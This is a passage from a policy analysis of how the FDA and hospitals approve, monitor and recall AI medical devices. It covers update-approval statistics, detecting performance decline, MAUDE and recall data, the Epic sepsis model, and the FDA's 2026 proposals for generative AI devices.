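A rule can also miss deterioration by tracking the wrong measure. Chakraborty (2026), in *Beyond P-Values*, suggests borrowing measures from finance and from the theory of repeated decisions. One is calibration error over time, the average gap between the probabilities a system predicts and how often the event happens. Another is conditional value at risk, which in this setting could be the average harm among the worst 5% of cases. The third is cumulative regret, the total extra harm from the decisions made compared with the best decisions in hindsight.

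In Chakraborty's simulation of a model in use for 12 months, the AUC (the measure of ranking used in the X-ray experiment) stayed at about 0.83, while calibration error grew from 0.02 to 0.12 and the average loss in the worst 5% of cases grew from 0.08 to 0.28. Both crossed their safety thresholds by the sixth month. A doctor who treats patients above a certain predicted risk would have been treating the wrong number of people, even though the system still ranked patients about as well as before.

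This is a good reason to track more than one measure, but the proposal is not yet an approval rule. The simulation is a toy example, and the paper gives no error rate for a sequence of updates. The worst 5% of 200 cases is only ten patients, too few for a reliable estimate. Regret is even harder to estimate, because nobody observes what would have happened to a patient under a different decision.

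### Using the same test twice

The policies of Feng, Emerson and Simon require new cases for every proposal. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues show what can happen if a maker reuses old cases instead. Four of the paper's six authors worked at the FDA.

In one simulation, a developer tested 50 updates on the same 100 cases and learned only whether each had passed. The original model was already the best possible, so every update made it worse. The developer adjusted the weight on an irrelevant variable and, whenever an update passed, pushed it further in the same direction. Testing each update at the 10% significance level approved at least one inferior version in 75% of the 400 runs. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but on average it had fallen by 0.025.

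A correction has to allow for every sequence of passes and failures that could have shaped the developer's choices. For 15 updates, there are 32,767 possible tests. Dividing the permitted error equally among them keeps the overall error under control but rejects many good updates. In a second simulation, with 800 cases and mostly good updates, this simple correction approved an average of two updates out of 15. A more efficient correction approved 5.5 with the same 10% limit on error, but it required the developer to describe in advance how the model was expected to be updated. The modification protocol in an FDA change plan already describes this to some extent.

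Unlimited fresh test data would allow a much stronger guarantee. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) studies AI systems that analyse data, including one that decides whether two drug products deliver the same amount of the active substance. The researchers can simulate studies of products known to differ, so they can test every update on new data with known answers. They also compare every version with the same fixed analysis, so small losses cannot build up from one version to the next.

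The method allows at most a 0.5% chance of ever releasing a version whose rate of false claims is too high, however many updates follow. Each update gets a smaller share of this permitted error than the last. The share for update *r* is proportional to 1/*r*², so the shares never add up to more than a fixed total. The first update gets 0.24% and the tenth gets 0.0024%. Tests this strict would soon become impractical with real patients, but the method uses simulated studies, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of *r*.

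In 20 runs of ten updates, the drug system's rate of false claims never exceeded 4.5%, compared with up to 9.8% without any checks. It achieved 82% of the statistical power an ideal choice of updates would have given. The guarantee covers only the scenarios the researchers simulated. In other scenarios, the rate sometimes exceeded the 5% target, reaching up to 5.8%. Sun and colleagues suggest using the method for FDA change plans, but it would suit few medical devices unless their makers could simulate realistic patients.

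### The data and measures that every rule needs

The main constraint is the supply of real, labelled cases. In the bio-creep study's simulation of steady decline, the maker received 239,000 labelled cases over 200 steps. Makers of many specialist devices will never have that many, and with fewer they must wait longer for each decision or accept more mistakes.

The cases also have to represent every site that will use the next version, as the experiment by Wu and colleagues showed. They need correct labels too, because wrong ones can make a good update look bad. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) lists treatment prompted by the AI among the difficulties. If a nurse responds to an alarm and prevents an emergency, the correct warning may be recorded as a false alarm. A rule that relied on those records could favour a new version that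 gave no warning.

Finally, someone has to choose the measures and margins before seeing the results. With a five-point margin on sensitivity, an update could miss 50 more of every 1,000 sick patients and still be acceptable. A margin on overall sensitivity also does little to protect small groups. If a tenth of the sick patients belong to one group and the system's sensitivity for them falls by 30 points, overall sensitivity falls by only three points, and the update would pass if it improved specificity slightly. A separate test for that group could catch the problem, but only with enough cases from the group, and each added test makes it harder for good updates to pass.

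## How well does monitoring catch a system that has got worse?

A system can get worse between updates because the conditions around it have changed, and a rule for approving updates does not address this. Somebody has to notice the decline from evidence gathered in ordinary use. Much depends on this monitoring in the United States. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), the FDA had authorised more than 1,450 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, and randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of them.

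### What there is to monitor

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as patients' ages or scanner settings | At once | Cases that look the same as before but now call for a different answer |
| Outputs, such as the share of patients flagged | At once | Errors that leave the share unchanged |
| Confirmed outcomes, such as biopsy results | Days to years later | Patients whom nobody followed up |
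| Complaints from staff and patients | Whenever somebody notices a failure | Failures that nobody recognises, and tools that staff have stopped using |
| Incident reports to the FDA | Usually up to 30 days after the maker learns of the event | Most problems that do not threaten death or serious injury |

Inputs and outputs are easy to monitor because the software already handles them, but they don't show whether its answers are right. If a scan reader that usually flags 10% of patients starts to flag 15%, the software may have got worse, or a new clinic may be sending it sicker patients. The share could also stay at 10% while the software flags the wrong people. Checking its accuracy requires confirmed outcomes. A biopsy may confirm a suspected tumour within a week, but a tumour that the software missed may not be found for years.

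Complaints depend on somebody recognising a failure and thinking it worth mentioning. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of doctors who ignore a triage tool because they find it unhelpful. They have no reason to complain, so the maker never hears of the problem and has nothing to report.

A hospital can use the fast signals to decide when to collect the slow ones. A jump in the share of flagged patients, for example, might prompt specialists to review a few hundred recent cases. This works less well for a gradual decline that never produces a jump.

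### How many cases it takes to notice a decline

Suppose a system detected 90% of sick patients when the regulator assessed it, and its sensitivity has since fallen to 85%. A hospital wants an 80% chance of noticing the fall (the power of the test), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of confirmed cases it needs is roughly:

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ (0.90 − 0.85)]² ≈ 250

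The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. If 1% of patients have the disease, it takes about 25,000 patients to get 250 cases.

The hospital has to verify outcomes for the patients the system cleared as well as those it flagged, because the missed cases are among the cleared patients. Suppose the system also wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients. Before the decline, it would flag about 2,700 of the 25,000, of whom 225 would be sick. The other 25 sick patients would be among the 22,300 it cleared. A hospital that checked only the flagged patients would see true cases fall from 225 to about 212, a drop that chance or a slightly healthier group of patients could easily explain.

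A hospital that scans 5,000 such patients a year would need five years to collect 250 cases. Larger declines can be detected with fewer cases. A fall from 90% to 80% takes only about 70, but the hospital would still need well over a year to collect them. Twenty hospitals of this size could pool their data and reach 250 cases in three months.

But pooling can hide a local failure. If sensitivity drops from 90% to 60% at one of the 20 hospitals, the pooled figure falls by only 1.5 percentage points. Detecting a change that small would take about 2,600 cases, or more than two and a half years of data from all 20 hospitals. The affected hospital could detect its own 30-point drop from about 13 cases, which it would see in three months. Monitoring therefore has to include both the pooled results and each hospital's own.

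These figures are optimistic in two ways. First, they treat the original 90% as exact, but it is normally an estimate from a limited test. A hospital that has to compare equal-sized samples from before and after the decline needs about 540 cases in each. Second, the figures assume that the hospital tests only once. If it tested a new batch of cases every month at the 5% level, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and a stricter threshold would require more cases.

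### When the prediction changes the outcome

Even complete follow-up can mislead if staff act on the system's predictions. Suppose that each year a system warns that 100 patients are about to deteriorate, and 30 of them would do so without extra care. In the first year, nurses respond to the warnings and prevent ten of the 30 emergencies, so the records show 20 correct warnings out of 100. In the second year, the nurses respond better and prevent 20, so the records show only ten. The system appears to have become half as accurate, although it has not changed. If the maker retrains it on these records, it may learn to rate such patients as safe.

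The bias can also make a system look more accurate than it is. A warning may lead a doctor to order tests that find a mild disease nobody would otherwise have diagnosed, and the warning then counts as correct. Patients without a warning get fewer tests, so the cases the system missed are less likely to appear in the records.

One remedy is to run a system silently, so that it makes predictions but staff do not see them. Staff reactions then cannot affect the measurement, but patients get no benefit from the system while it runs silently. Withholding a random sample of warnings would allow continuous measurement, but some of the withheld warnings might have saved a life. A hospital can also check whether the system gave its warning before any doctor had acted on the same suspicion, which at least shows whether the warning contained anything new.

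### What reaches the FDA's database

Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. They usually have 30 days to report, but only five when a case needs urgent action to protect public health. Babic and colleagues searched MAUDE, the FDA's database of these reports, for 823 AI devices cleared through the 510(k) route and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

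Most of the reports concerned a few products, including a laboratory system that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a home blood glucose monitor (275). The paper says that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of reports, but its table implies a lower share, with about 82% coming from the four largest product categories. Either way, the database contains little or nothing about most AI devices.

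None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 32% lacked its date, compared with 22% for medical devices generally. Without a place or a date, an investigator can't tell whether failures cluster at one hospital or began after an update. The event categories were also unreliable. Only two reports were filed as deaths, both involving the glucose monitor, and neither death had an apparent connection with the device. One injury report involved a false negative on a heart scan, which the company traced to a human analyst's mistake.

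The number of reports also doesn't reliably show how dangerous a device is. Some of the glucose monitor's reports described user mistakes, such as using an expired cartridge, and its maker may be diligent about reporting. A platform for monitoring hospital patients had only two reports, but both described failures to send emergency alerts to the right people. MAUDE does not record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

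Better forms would help with missing dates, but not with faults that are visible only across many patients. Suppose a system gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy. This is not evidence of a malfunction, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If the system gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is badly wrong, but no single case shows the error, so nobody has an incident to report. Most drift is also undetectable from single cases, as is worse performance for one ethnic group.

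Babic and colleagues suggest that makers also report every quarter on significant changes to the training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use the device. They concede that conditions can change without the maker knowing. Quarterly reports would therefore be most useful if hospitals had to tell makers about such changes.

The FDA has acknowledged that incident reports can be late, incomplete or missing, according to a 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. STAT News' *A Provocative Proposal Asks the FDA to Let Some AI Devices* (2026) cites that report in covering a proposal to let some devices go on sale without premarket review, which would make monitoring the main protection. Gary Weissman, who studies the regulation of clinical AI, told STAT that the monitoring infrastructure at the FDA and in health systems was "woefully insufficient".

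### What recalls show

Recalls are better evidence of a real problem, because a company has accepted that something needs correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps* matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. The study found 182 recall events affecting 60 devices, 109 of them due to diagnostic or measurement errors. A fault that affected several devices could count several times. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all 510(k) devices. That could mean many faults were already present at clearance, when a better test might have found them.

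Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the recall odds of those from private companies. The researchers suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too early. But public companies may also sell more devices to more hospitals, which would give faults more chances to be noticed. The analysis did not adjust for sales.

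Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in the raw figures for a slightly smaller set of 903 devices. Companies recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between devices, the gap was much less certain. For a typical device with no safety reports, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost entirely. Clinical testing probably reduces recalls, but these studies cannot show by how much. Published studies aren't always informative, either. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which covers the same 903 devices, found clinical studies for 13 of the 43 recalled devices, but details of the study's design for only four of those 13.

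Ren and colleagues found that 22 of the 43 recalled devices in their paper had no matching report in either MAUDE or the safety notices of 18 European countries. Somebody found the problems with those devices in a way that the main public databases didn't record. The researchers matched records by the names of devices and makers, so they may have missed some reports. Even so, a regulator or hospital that relied on these databases would have had no warning of many of the problems.

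Faults that are easy to see also seem more likely to lead to a recall. Companies recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of the software-only products. Hardware can break in more ways, which may explain much of the difference. But a cracked casing is also easier to notice than a small loss of sensitivity, and a software company may fix a fault in a routine update without calling it a recall.

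### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that used patients' records to warn of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic kept the model's details proprietary, and outside researchers began publishing their own tests in 2021. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in external tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. At 0.47, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance.

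These tests did not show that the model had deteriorated, since it may have been weak at some hospitals from the start. Local monitoring would have revealed that too, but *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that hospitals often install such tools without testing them on their own patients. The paper also points to a possible design flaw. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise the alarm about patients whose doctors already suspected an infection.

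In 2022, the FDA issued final guidance that brought several risk-scoring tools, including software for predicting sepsis, under its oversight. MedTech Dive reports that many had previously been exempt if clinicians could check the basis of the recommendations for themselves. That year, Epic also released a second version of its model, which each hospital can tune to its own past patients.

Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. It did better than the old version at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. It still needed local checks, because catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alarm threshold of 14 at one site and 37 at another. At those settings, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients went on to develop sepsis.

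The result also depends on how researchers count successes. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. At the University of Michigan, it caught 60% of cases when researchers counted any score above the threshold before the onset of sepsis as a success. When they checked whether each score correctly predicted sepsis within the next four hours, sensitivity was 25%. A hospital that changed its counting method between two reviews could therefore mistake the change for a collapse in performance, or miss a real collapse.

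These figures exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count available, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The 60% sensitivity applies to the other 70%, so the model gave a usable warning in only about 42% of all sepsis cases.

The new version's alerts may also have influenced its own results. The researchers counted patients as having sepsis only if they had signs of organ failure and a doctor had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, so a patient whose organs were failing for another reason could count as a correct prediction. This would favour the new version over the old one, which was running silently by then. Wong and colleagues found that the overall rate of sepsis had not changed after the switch, which is reassuring,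 but the alerts could still have changed which patients received the label. When the researchers counted only warnings that came before a doctor's first relevant order, the AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

### Detecting a problem and acting on it

By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, but more than 100 still had the original. Critical studies had been available for four years and a replacement for three, so lack of evidence can hardly explain the delay. Some of these organisations may have found that the old model works well enough for their patients. Replacing it also takes effort, since all four health systems in the study tuned the new version to their own records first. Others may have left the old model running because nobody was responsible for deciding whether to switch it off.

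Recalls can also stay open for years. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps*, 59% of the recall events were still unresolved when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years. An open recall does not always mean that patients are still at risk. Some recalls, like iRhythm's, consist only of new instructions, and the FDA's data could still list such a recall as open long after doctors had received them. Even so, the figures show that it can take years to finish correcting a fault after it is found.

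iRhythm's case involved both kinds of failure. The company had the complaints for years before it corrected the labelling, while the FDA learned of the problem only when it inspected the files. More data would have helped the regulator but not the company, which needed a stronger reason to act on what it had.

Detecting more problems requires more data on outcomes, better samples and reports that reach someone outside the company, but there also need to be deadlines for acting on those problems and someone with the authority to withdraw a system. The recall study suggests one such measure, a time-limited clearance that lapses unless the maker supplies confirmatory data. A doubtful device would then leave the market by default, whereas now it stays on sale until somebody acts against it. However, hospitals could lose a useful device because its maker could not afford the study.

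### Who should do the monitoring

The FDA has not settled how to measure performance in use. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the agency asked the public on 30 September 2025 for methods that already work at scale in clinical settings. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that the usual tests, on past data or fixed benchmarks, "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". Its six groups of questions cover performance measures, monitoring methods, data sources, triggers for closer review, user behaviour, and practical barriers such as cost and privacy.

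One question in the regulator's request for comment was how respondents "define and respond to performance degradation". This is a basic question for a regulator that has already authorised more than a thousand devices, but asking it is better than imposing a definition that hospitals cannot apply. The request, which closed on 1 December 2025, proposed no rules, unlike the EU's AI Act, which will require providers of high-risk systems to have a monitoring plan.

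In practice, much of the work falls to hospitals. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and an industry group called the Coalition for Health AI published recommendations that leave most of the burden with individual facilities. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor who co-wrote the MAUDE study, called for changes to ease that burden in Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026). He was especially concerned about small hospital systems, because not every system can afford to evaluate and monitor AI. He also said that federal regulators never review the vast majority of medical AI.

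A hospital is well placed to monitor its own system because it holds the patients' records, knows when it has changed its scanners or staffing, and can switch the system off the same day. For a common condition, a large hospital may have enough cases to detect a decline. MetroHealth in Cleveland, one of the four sites in the sepsis study, recorded 1,850 sepsis cases in just over a year. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 55% takes about 600 cases, so MetroHealth could do it in roughly four months, if it trusted its automated labels. A small hospital, or a large one monitoring a rare disease, could take years to collect enough cases.

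The maker can pool data from many hospitals and repair the fault, but it often can't see what happened to the patients, and it may lose sales if problems come to light. A regulator could require everyone to measure performance in the same way, though it would still depend on hospitals for the data. It would probably be best if hospitals collected outcomes by a common method, makers analysed the data both pooled and by site, and someone independent saw the results. Somebody would have to pay small hospitals for their share of the work.

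American law makes such an arrangement difficult because oversight depends on who supplies a system and how it is used. Maya Sandalow of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, says in Federal News Network's *A lot of health AI isn’t where you think it is* (2026) that different bodies may regulate the same AI in different places. UC San Diego complains in its *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that researchers and AI companies can face more scrutiny than vendors of electronic records for models that do the same thing. Weissman explains in Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* that academic medical centres that build their own models mostly consider themselves exempt from FDA oversight, because they believe it covers only companies that market across state lines.

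Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. His 2026 proposal, summarised in RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, would regulate these models, but not as commercial medical devices. Three experts interviewed for the article supported the idea. A report in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* instead proposes expanding the FDA's oversight and developing better tools for measuring how well AI works in clinical settings, according to Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight* (2025).

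Gottlieb's idea has some merit for monitoring. A centre that builds its own model can see the model, the patients and the outcomes, and can correct a fault without waiting for a vendor. But it would be judging its own work, without other hospitals' results to help it spot a problem. Even a large centre may also have too few cases of a rare disease to judge the model's performance. The argument is weaker still if the centre passes its model to a small community hospital, because the model was built for different patients and the hospital might have neither the staff nor the cases to find out how well it worked.

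## Should a generative device be approved on weaker evidence if it is watched more closely?

Monitoring of medical AI has large gaps, yet the FDA is considering whether to rely on it more for devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Generative AI produces new text or images in response to what a user enters. The FDA's device centre raised the idea in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released on 18 August 2026. The paper is neither guidance nor policy, and it leaves open whether the FDA has the legal powers to do what it describes. The centre asked 26 questions and took comments until 19 October.

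Few generative devices have come before the FDA. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative one. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites a counterexample, an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The disagreement may be about what counts as generative. Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) counts a device as generative only if the generative model is integral to its output or functionality.

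### Why a fixed test set falls short

An AI device that reads scans takes one kind of image and gives one of a few answers, so its maker can test it on a representative sample of scans. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA as acknowledging that a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs for this kind of testing to be practical.

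Suppose a chatbot advises patients on their symptoms, and the right advice depends on 20 yes-or-no details. Those details can combine in more than a million ways, and differences in how patients describe them add further variation. A test set of 5,000 conversations would cover less than 0.5% of the combinations.

The chatbot's answers to the same question also vary. If it gives dangerous advice one time in 50 when asked a particular question, testers who ask once have a 98% chance of missing the problem, and testers who ask ten times still have an 82% chance.

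A test result also describes only one configuration of the device. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the parts that may change after the test, including the model, the prompts, the retrieval method, and the guardrails that keep the device within its task.

Finally, it may be unclear what the test should cover. A maker might offer a chatbot to explain laboratory results, but patients will ask it whether to stop taking their tablets. The FDA pointed out in 2024 that a device's risk is hard to assess when the limits of its intended use are uncertain.

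### Two measures of risk

The FDA proposes to judge each function of a device by how independently it acts and how much harm could result from relying on a wrong answer. The scale for independence runs from giving information, to directing someone to do something, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone.

Innolitics reports several FDA examples of how devices are placed on the grid. Advice to use hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low, while advice on adjusting a daily insulin dose is high, even though the device only provides information. Among devices that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection carries less risk than one that orders clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

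The FDA would judge an answer by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not turn a firm instruction into mere information. It would also look at whole conversations, because a chatbot may start with general facts and end by telling the patient what to do. A device that sent everyone with chest pain to hospital would never miss a heart attack, but the FDA would count the needless visits as harm.

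These distinctions are sensible, but the FDA has not attached any requirements to them. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency does not say how much evidence each region of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. A maker can therefore tell roughly where its product falls on the grid but still not know what it has to prove.

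### An examination for software

Medical schools and licensing boards assess trainee doctors through examinations and supervised practice, rather than testing them on every patient they might meet. The FDA is considering a similar "competency-based" approach for generative devices. It would apply to the finished device as users will receive it, because the same model may behave differently with other instructions and safeguards.

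The first stage is benchmarking, which means running the device through large, reusable sets of test cases without involving patients in care. The FDA lists ten areas to test, and the maker would choose among them according to the device's use and risk:

- **Safety:** recognising emergencies, staying within the permitted task, and admitting uncertainty.
- **Clinical proficiency:** medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations such as drug doses, and communication.
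- **Generalisability:** consistent performance when users reword a question, and across groups of patients.
- **Agentic conduct:** for devices that plan and carry out several steps, noticing when a tool has failed and stopping for human approval before an irreversible action.

The second stage is clinical confirmation. The maker could run the device on past patients' records, or silently on live cases in "shadow" mode. The maker could also test it with trained actors playing patients, or ask clinicians to judge its answers in real cases. The most demanding option is a prospective study, in which the maker follows patients as they use the device. The FDA suggests that not every device would need one.

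Lenz (2026), a specialist in device regulation, observes in her commentary *Regulating a Moving Target* that these two stages are essentially the checks device makers already know as verification and validation. She thinks makers still need an explanation of how to define what a generative device must do, since the pass mark has to come from that definition.

Public benchmarks also have weaknesses, which the FDA acknowledges. A foundation model may have seen the questions during training, the leading models may all score near the maximum, or the questions may not resemble real patients' cases. New test cases that are kept private would help, and the FDA is considering whether independent organisations could maintain them.

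The comparison with doctors is also imperfect. A doctor who passes a difficult examination has usually mastered the simpler skills beneath it, but software can answer a specialist's question correctly and still fail at something any nurse would get right. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and model developers, objected to general "competency" for a related reason. It wants the FDA to evaluate particular tasks, so that a good result does not imply human-like ability. That seems right, and the FDA's ten areas could accommodate it if makers reported a separate result for each instead of one combined score.

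For questions with no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing a device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. The choice matters because a device whose mistakes are acceptable by the median clinician's standard might still repeat the same mistake with every similar patient in the country, whereas different doctors tend to make different mistakes.

### Checks after release

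The FDA describes three ways to monitor a generative device, and each can detect something that the others may miss.

Periodic re-benchmarking repeats the original tests on the same cases, so a lower score suggests that the device has changed. But if patients start asking about a new drug, the device may do worse in practice while its score holds steady.

Clinicians could also review samples of real conversations. They would see what patients actually ask, but finding rare errors requires large samples. Suppose a device has 100,000 conversations a month and makes a serious error in one of every 1,000. A reviewer who reads 300 has a 26% chance of seeing any of the 100 errors. Detecting a doubling of the error rate would require about 8,000 conversations, by the method used earlier for a fall in sensitivity. At five minutes each, a clinician would need about 670 hours to review them.

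The third method is automated monitoring for degradation, which could cover every conversation. The FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this work. Suppose one of them flags 95% of serious errors and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable conversations. It would flag about 5,090 of the 100,000 conversations, including 95 of the 100 with errors. Most flags would be false alarms, but the flagged conversations would still contain far more errors than the roughly five a clinician would find by reading 5,090 chosen at random.

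An automated reviewer could therefore be very useful, but only if it does not share the device's blind spots. If both rely on the same foundation model, the reviewer may approve the mistakes it should catch. According to Innolitics, the FDA would expect an AI that grades benchmark answers to be independent of the device maker and the model's developer. The same independence would make sense for monitoring, as would regular human checks of conversations the AI had passed.

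### The proposed exchange

The central question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks at approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards.

Innolitics, a firm that helps companies build generative devices and get them cleared, strongly favours accepting weaker evidence before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, and has argued for this publicly since 2024. A premarket study tests one version of the device on one group of patients, months before launch, and the company has to pay for it before earning anything. Monitoring continues for as long as the device is in use and can reveal failures that nobody predicted.

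Innolitics adds that any serious manufacturer will monitor its device anyway. If that is true, the FDA would be accepting weaker evidence in exchange for monitoring it would have gotten regardless. But the review that found surveillance plans for only 9% of AI healthcare tools suggests otherwise. In that case, the FDA would need a way to make manufacturers do the monitoring they promised.

If the FDA accepted a smaller premarket test, it might miss serious errors that a larger one would catch. Suppose a maker tests its device on 1,000 conversations and clinicians find no serious errors. The maker can be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below three in 1,000. If it tests only 300 conversations and clinicians find none, it can be equally confident only that the rate is below one in 100. A device that makes a serious error in one of every 200 conversations would have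 a 22% chance of making none in the smaller test, compared with less than 1% in the larger test.

If that device then handles 100,000 conversations in its first month, it will make about 500 serious errors. Clinicians who review 300 of those conversations have a 78% chance of seeing at least one error. If the FDA instead limits the release to 1,000 conversations a month, the device will make only about five serious errors in that month, and the same review has about the same chance of finding one. Accepting weaker evidence in return for closer monitoring is therefore much more attractive when the release starts small and expands only as the evidence improves.

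The answer also depends on the harm a mistake could cause. Monitoring is a poor substitute for testing when that harm is irreversible, as follows from the earlier model of when testing first is worthwhile. Weaker initial evidence might be reasonable for a device that gives advice about a rash, but not for one that orders clot-dissolving drugs, which can cause fatal bleeding.

### When the supplier changes the model

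Many generative devices will run on another company's foundation model. The FDA asks how a device maker should detect and assess a change that the supplier makes. The EU's AI Act also leaves this question open, because it does not expressly require the supplier to give notice of such a change.

The FDA is considering several levels of control over model changes, from a record in the maker's files to authorisation before the change takes effect. A PCCP could cover some changes, but the maker can follow its plan only if it knows that the model has changed. Innolitics proposed in 2024 that makers repeat a test every night to catch unannounced changes. This would catch large changes but might miss smaller ones at first. If a device normally gets ten of 500 test cases wrong, chance alone could produce anything from about four to 16 errors, so an update that raised the average to 15 might go unnoticed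 for several nights.

A contract that fixes the version and requires notice would be more reliable. Even then, the supplier may eventually retire that version, so the maker needs enough time to test the replacement.

The FDA also suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". The model's developer would give the agency confidential information about the model, and device makers could refer to it in their submissions with the developer's permission. Innolitics lists possible contents, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare, results for different patient groups, and commitments to give notice of updates.

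Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive, compares giving the FDA a file about a model to how a maker of gel capsules can tell the agency what its capsules contain without telling the drug companies that use them. Such a file could spare each device maker from seeking the same information and help reviewers who would otherwise know little about the model. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that limited information about these models makes it hard to attribute errors to the device itself.

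However, Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that submitting a file would not authorise the model for any use, and that each device maker would still have to show that its device is safe and effective. Because the file is confidential, the device maker might not see the information it needs to investigate a fault. The file would also go out of date whenever the model changed, unless the developer kept its promise to report updates.

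Developers might not take part. The FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose". A device maker could prefer suppliers that have filed, but it will have little influence over a supplier if medical devices account for a small part of that supplier's sales.

### How earlier promises turned out

Lenz points out that FDA guidance already allows a form of the proposed exchange, in which postmarket data can settle some remaining questions about devices in the premarket approval and De Novo routes. In her experience, though, the device centre has been reluctant to accept this. That is one practitioner's observation and not a count of decisions, but it suggests that changing the written policy might not change what reviewers demand.

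Drug regulation offers a longer record. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious condition on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and the company must then run a trial to confirm that patients benefit. In a 2024 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff examined 46 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, and companies had withdrawn ten. The other seven were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years. Only 20 of the 46 had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life in a confirmatory trial.

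Most of these cases did reach a decision, but it often took years. At least nine drugs gained regular approval without evidence that patients lived longer or better.

Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, shows how long a correction can take. The FDA approved it in 2011 after a trial with 463 women. In the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, published in 2019, 11.0% of those on the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. The FDA proposed withdrawing approval in 2020 and did so in April 2023, 12 years after granting it.

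The Government Accountability Office reported in 2015 that, of 313 device studies the FDA had required as a condition of approval since 2007, 20% were complete and 72% were still under way. Of 392 surveillance studies the FDA had ordered since 2008 for devices already on sale, 88% were inactive. Some may be inactive because the maker stopped selling the device or combined several studies into one, but far fewer studies were finished than ordered.

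Monitoring software should be easier than running a drug trial. The software's maker does not have to recruit patients who could take an approved drug without joining the trial, and it may already have records of every conversation. But it often will not know what happened to the patient afterwards, and it has the same commercial reason as a drug maker to delay reporting bad news.

In December 2022, Congress responded to delays in confirmatory drug trials in the same law that created the legal basis for PCCPs. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. An equivalent rule for generative devices would require the monitoring system to be working, with hospitals already supplying data, before the first sale. The time-limited clearance suggested in the recall study would add protection.

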